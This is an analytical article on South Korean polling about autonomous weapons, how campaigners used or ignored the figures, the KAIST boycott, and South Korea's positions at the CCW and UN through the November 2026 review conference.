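South Korea should have been the campaigners' best example in January 2019. Two months earlier, at the annual CCW meeting, it had joined Russia, Israel and the United States in saying it would not support treaty negotiations, but public opposition to the weapons was much higher in South Korea (74%) than in Russia (59%), the United States (52%) or Israel (41%).

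Human Rights Watch reported both the 74% and the refusal, but in separate paragraphs, without connecting them. Amnesty International came closer to connecting them in *Public opposition to killer robots grows* (2019), a release that called states blocking a ban "totally out of step with public opinion". It contrasted the refusal with the poll results in Russia and the United States, and the next sentence gave South Korea's 74%, describing the country as a leading developer of the technology. The release gave no figure for Israel, where opposition was below half and would not have supported the argument.

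The contrast between the poll results and government policy is also weaker than it looks, because Ipsos didn't ask about a treaty. A South Korean who opposed the use of autonomous weapons could still have agreed with the government's refusal to support a treaty, for instance because they doubted that North Korea would comply with one.

In its 2021 release, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed the largest rises in opposition since 2018 but reported South Korea's 65% without saying that it was a fall. It didn't identify the other countries where opposition fell either, but it did say that opposition had risen in only 13 of the 26 countries polled both times. Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, said that public sentiment against the weapons "has not diminished". That was true of the international average but not of the South Korean figure.

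The Campaign also left South Korea out of its list of the five countries most active in developing and testing such weapons: Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Israel. Two years earlier, Human Rights Watch had named South Korea among the big investors. The Campaign didn't explain the omission in its release, but it probably wasn't hiding an unfavorable result, since South Korea's 65% would have been the highest on the list.

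Campaigners still cite the 2020 poll. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) mentioned it as a sign of public backing for a treaty, alongside a new survey in which 94% of British respondents supported one. The article appeared in a newsletter belonging to Lex International, which commissioned Ipsos's 2024 wave.

### Polls and the "public conscience"

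Opinion polls don't normally affect what the law of war permits. The argument that they should in this case relies on the Martens Clause, a passage in the preamble to one of the protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Under the clause, principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people in cases that existing law doesn't cover. Proponents argue that the public conscience matters here because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. If polls show that most people find the weapons unacceptable, they say, states have a reason to prohibit them.

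In a statement to the CCW, Human Rights Watch (2018) argued that under the Martens Clause, states should not develop weapons that offend the public conscience, and urged them to write this into law. It cited protests by AI experts and Google employees as evidence of public "revulsion", but didn't mention the first Ipsos poll, which was more than a year old by then.

The legal part of the argument is contested. In the American Society of International Law's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, Benjamin Perrin says only that "it may be argued" that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines crosses the line. He also describes a widespread consensus that existing international law fully applies to these weapons. A government could therefore reply that existing law already covers them and the clause adds little.

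In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, a paper on autonomous weapon systems, Millar and Moon accept that the clause gives the public a say but doubt that many polls measure the public's conscience well. Both worked with the Open Roboethics initiative, which ran its own international poll, so they don't oppose polling itself. They worry that people who know nothing about these weapons will rely on films they remember when answering a question asked without background information, an effect they call "Terminator Bias".

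Adding a purpose to the question can make the problem worse. Millar and Moon imagine asking whether a government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People could answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they have a view on terrorism. Mentioning enemies may also provoke anger, which affects moral judgment. Even irrelevant feelings can affect it. In one experiment Millar and Moon cite, people at a dirty table judged wrongdoing more harshly than people at a clean one.

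The Ipsos question meets these standards fairly well because it described the weapons and named no enemy. But respondents could answer in seconds, without hearing any argument for the other side, and the American experiment on drone accuracy suggests that one new fact can change many people's preferences. The 74% is decent evidence of South Koreans' first reaction to the idea in 2018, but much weaker evidence of what they would think after considering it, and "conscience" seems to require at least some consideration.

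The campaigners don't appear to have replied to this objection directly. They could point out that majorities in most countries opposed the weapons in all three waves, and that about two-thirds of opponents in 2018 and 2020 chose a moral reason. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that the results are noise, but it doesn't show that the opposition would survive a good counterargument. Testing that would take a study that gave people balanced information and time to discuss it before asking for their views.

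### Looking for the polls in South Korea

A single Korean-language web search found no article, speech or report citing the Ipsos results. The search didn't cover the records of the National Assembly, the defence ministry or the Defense Acquisition Program Administration, which buys the military's weapons. A lawmaker or official may well have quoted the polls in those records.

Korean peace groups have campaigned on the issue using arguments other than poll results. Korea Peace Now's *Factsheet* on killer robots, dated December 2020, almost two years after the 74% result, cites no poll. It warns that the weapons lack empathy, leave nobody clearly accountable, lower the threshold for war and can be hacked, and it criticises South Korea for not supporting a ban. The factsheet is in English, however, so it isn't a good guide to what activists tell a Korean audience.

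Peace Momo, a South Korean nonprofit, announced an international seminar on AI weapons in November 2024, according to Asia Economy's *'AI Killer Robots' Controlling Ukraine and Gaza Strip... Is This Okay?*. Its head, Moon A-young, later watched the CCW expert group's final session in Geneva. In Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), Moon criticised the group for dropping language on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability from its final report, saying this would make it harder to establish what had gone wrong after an accident. That concern resembles two of the reasons on Ipsos's list, accountability and technical failure, but the argument doesn't rely on public opinion.

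The most promising lead is a government research project on ethical standards for military AI. Kim reported in *The Approaching Era of 'Killer Robots'... Ethical Controversies Persist* (September 2022) that South Korea had commissioned the project in January 2022 and that it covered "international public opinion trends", among other subjects. The Ipsos polls were among the few international surveys on autonomous weapons at the time, so the researchers may have read them. But Kim doesn't name any poll, and the English article is a machine translation, so the original phrase might have referred to the views of other governments.

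### The KAIST boycott

On 20 February 2018 KAIST and the arms company Hanwha Systems opened a joint research centre for defence and AI. KAIST said its projects would include command and decision systems and object tracking and recognition. Media reports went further, and the boycott announcement published by the Future of Life Institute (2018) quoted a report that the centre would develop weapons able to "search for and eliminate targets without human control".

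Wareham wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, on 5 March, asking the government to explain the centre's purpose at the next CCW meeting and to adopt a national policy and legislation against fully autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, 2018). Wareham quoted the government's own earlier concerns but not the 2017 poll, although this was probably the most natural occasion the Campaign ever had to use a Korean figure.

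More than 50 AI researchers then announced a boycott of KAIST in early April. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales led them, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, according to Fortune (2018). The researchers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work on its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They also called the SGR-A1 sentry gun fully autonomous in the announcement, which the better evidence doesn't support.

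KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, quickly denied any intention of developing such weapons. The boycott continued at first because Walsh thought the statement left some questions unanswered (Crowder, 2018). The researchers called it off within days because of Shin's public assurances (*Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, Times Higher Education, 9 April 2018). According to *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST*, the university had pledged not to do research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

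The boycott quickly won a public commitment, probably because it threatened something a research university needs. It's unclear how much difference the commitment made. If Shin's denial was accurate, KAIST gave up nothing it had planned. The pledge also depends on the phrase "meaningful human control", which Millar and Moon note is hard to define. It bound one university, not the army or the arms industry.

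Human Rights Watch cited the scientists' boycott in its CCW statement on the day the boycott was reported to have ended, and Korea Peace Now still mentioned it in 2020. Campaigners used the protest as evidence of public feeling, but apparently did not use the Korean poll figures that way.

### What the government has said

South Korea's early position was close to the campaigners' concerns. At the CCW in 2015, its delegation said, "we are wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control", citing malfunctions, a possible accountability gap and ethics. These correspond to the three reasons Korean opponents chose most often in 2018, but the delegation spoke two years before Ipsos first polled Koreans on the subject.

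The South Korean government refused to support treaty negotiations in November 2018. In 2019 it again acknowledged "potentially grave challenges" and said it would help to develop "realistic international norms" in the long term, according to a Korea Peace Now factsheet. The factsheet also quotes a commitment to counter the North Korean threat through collaboration in "robotics and autonomous technologies". That is an explicit security reason for developing some of this technology, though not necessarily weapons that choose their own targets.

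By 2024 the government's emphasis had changed. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), published by the Campaign's research arm, Automated Decision Research, summarises South Korea's submission to the UN Secretary-General. The government agreed that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. But it said that "the degree of human involvement is not necessarily a requirement" for compliance, and that this would depend on the case. This doesn't strictly conflict with its earlier position, because a government can be wary of a weapon that it considers lawful. Still, the later position is hard to reconcile with the view of the 63% of Korean opponents who told Ipsos in 2018 that machines should not be allowed to kill.

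The government also wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where one country can block a decision. In a working paper for the November 2025 meeting, the Republic of Korea (2025) called the CCW's expert group the most appropriate forum and asked states to fulfil its mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". This was probably aimed at countries that wanted to move faster. Two months earlier, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, and more than 70 supported doing so a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's guide *The Political Landscape* (2025) lists South Korea among only 12 states opposed to a binding treaty.

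### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved another in October 2026. Published accounts only partly show how South Korea voted.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Not shown in the totals |
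| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Neither against nor abstaining |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Not shown in the totals |
| October 2026 (committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Not against |

South Korea's 2024 vote is the easiest to work out. Human Rights Watch (2024) names every country that voted no or abstained, and South Korea isn't among them. It could have missed the vote, but its CCW paper that November refers to a joint explanation of vote that it had delivered with other states (Republic of Korea, 2024). It therefore almost certainly voted yes, with reservations about the informal talks in New York that the resolution set up. It said it hoped the talks would contribute to the expert group's work.

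The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the totals for that year's vote. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* explains that the resolution asked the CCW to finish its draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Løvold names the five countries that voted against it (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) but not the nine that abstained, which may have included South Korea.

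A South Korean vote for the 2024 resolution would be weak evidence that the country wants a treaty. The resolution didn't order negotiations, so a government could support it and still oppose binding rules.

South Korea has been much more active on military AI in general. It hosted an international summit on the responsible military use of AI in Seoul in September 2024, and it leads a separate UN resolution on the subject with the Netherlands. The First Committee adopted that resolution for the third year running in October 2026, with 171 states in favour (Nguyen, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026). In its 2025 views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, South Korea wrote of the technology's "extraordinary potential" to transform military affairs. The government evidently wants to help write international norms for the responsible use of military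 AI rather than a ban on one kind of weapon.

### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's review conference in Geneva was the best chance so far to start treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed them in October (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). South Korea was not among them. A compromise proposal would have given states until 2028 to negotiate a binding protocol, and a clear majority backed it early in the week.

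The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it is still undecided whether the result will be legally binding. Løvold blames Russia and the United States and doesn't mention South Korea. South Korea's position at the conference is unclear, but it did not block the final text, which required consensus.

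Neither of South Korea's CCW papers from 2024 and 2025 mentions public opinion, and neither do the published extracts from its statements in 2015, 2019 and 2024. The government's stated reasons concern security, the law of war, technical and ethical risks, and the choice of forum. The absence of polls from these documents is weak evidence that they had no effect, because diplomats rarely cite surveys in such papers and officials may have discussed them in private. But the government refused to support treaty negotiations before the 74% figure was published and still opposed a binding treaty years later, so any effect the polls had on its position was too small to see.
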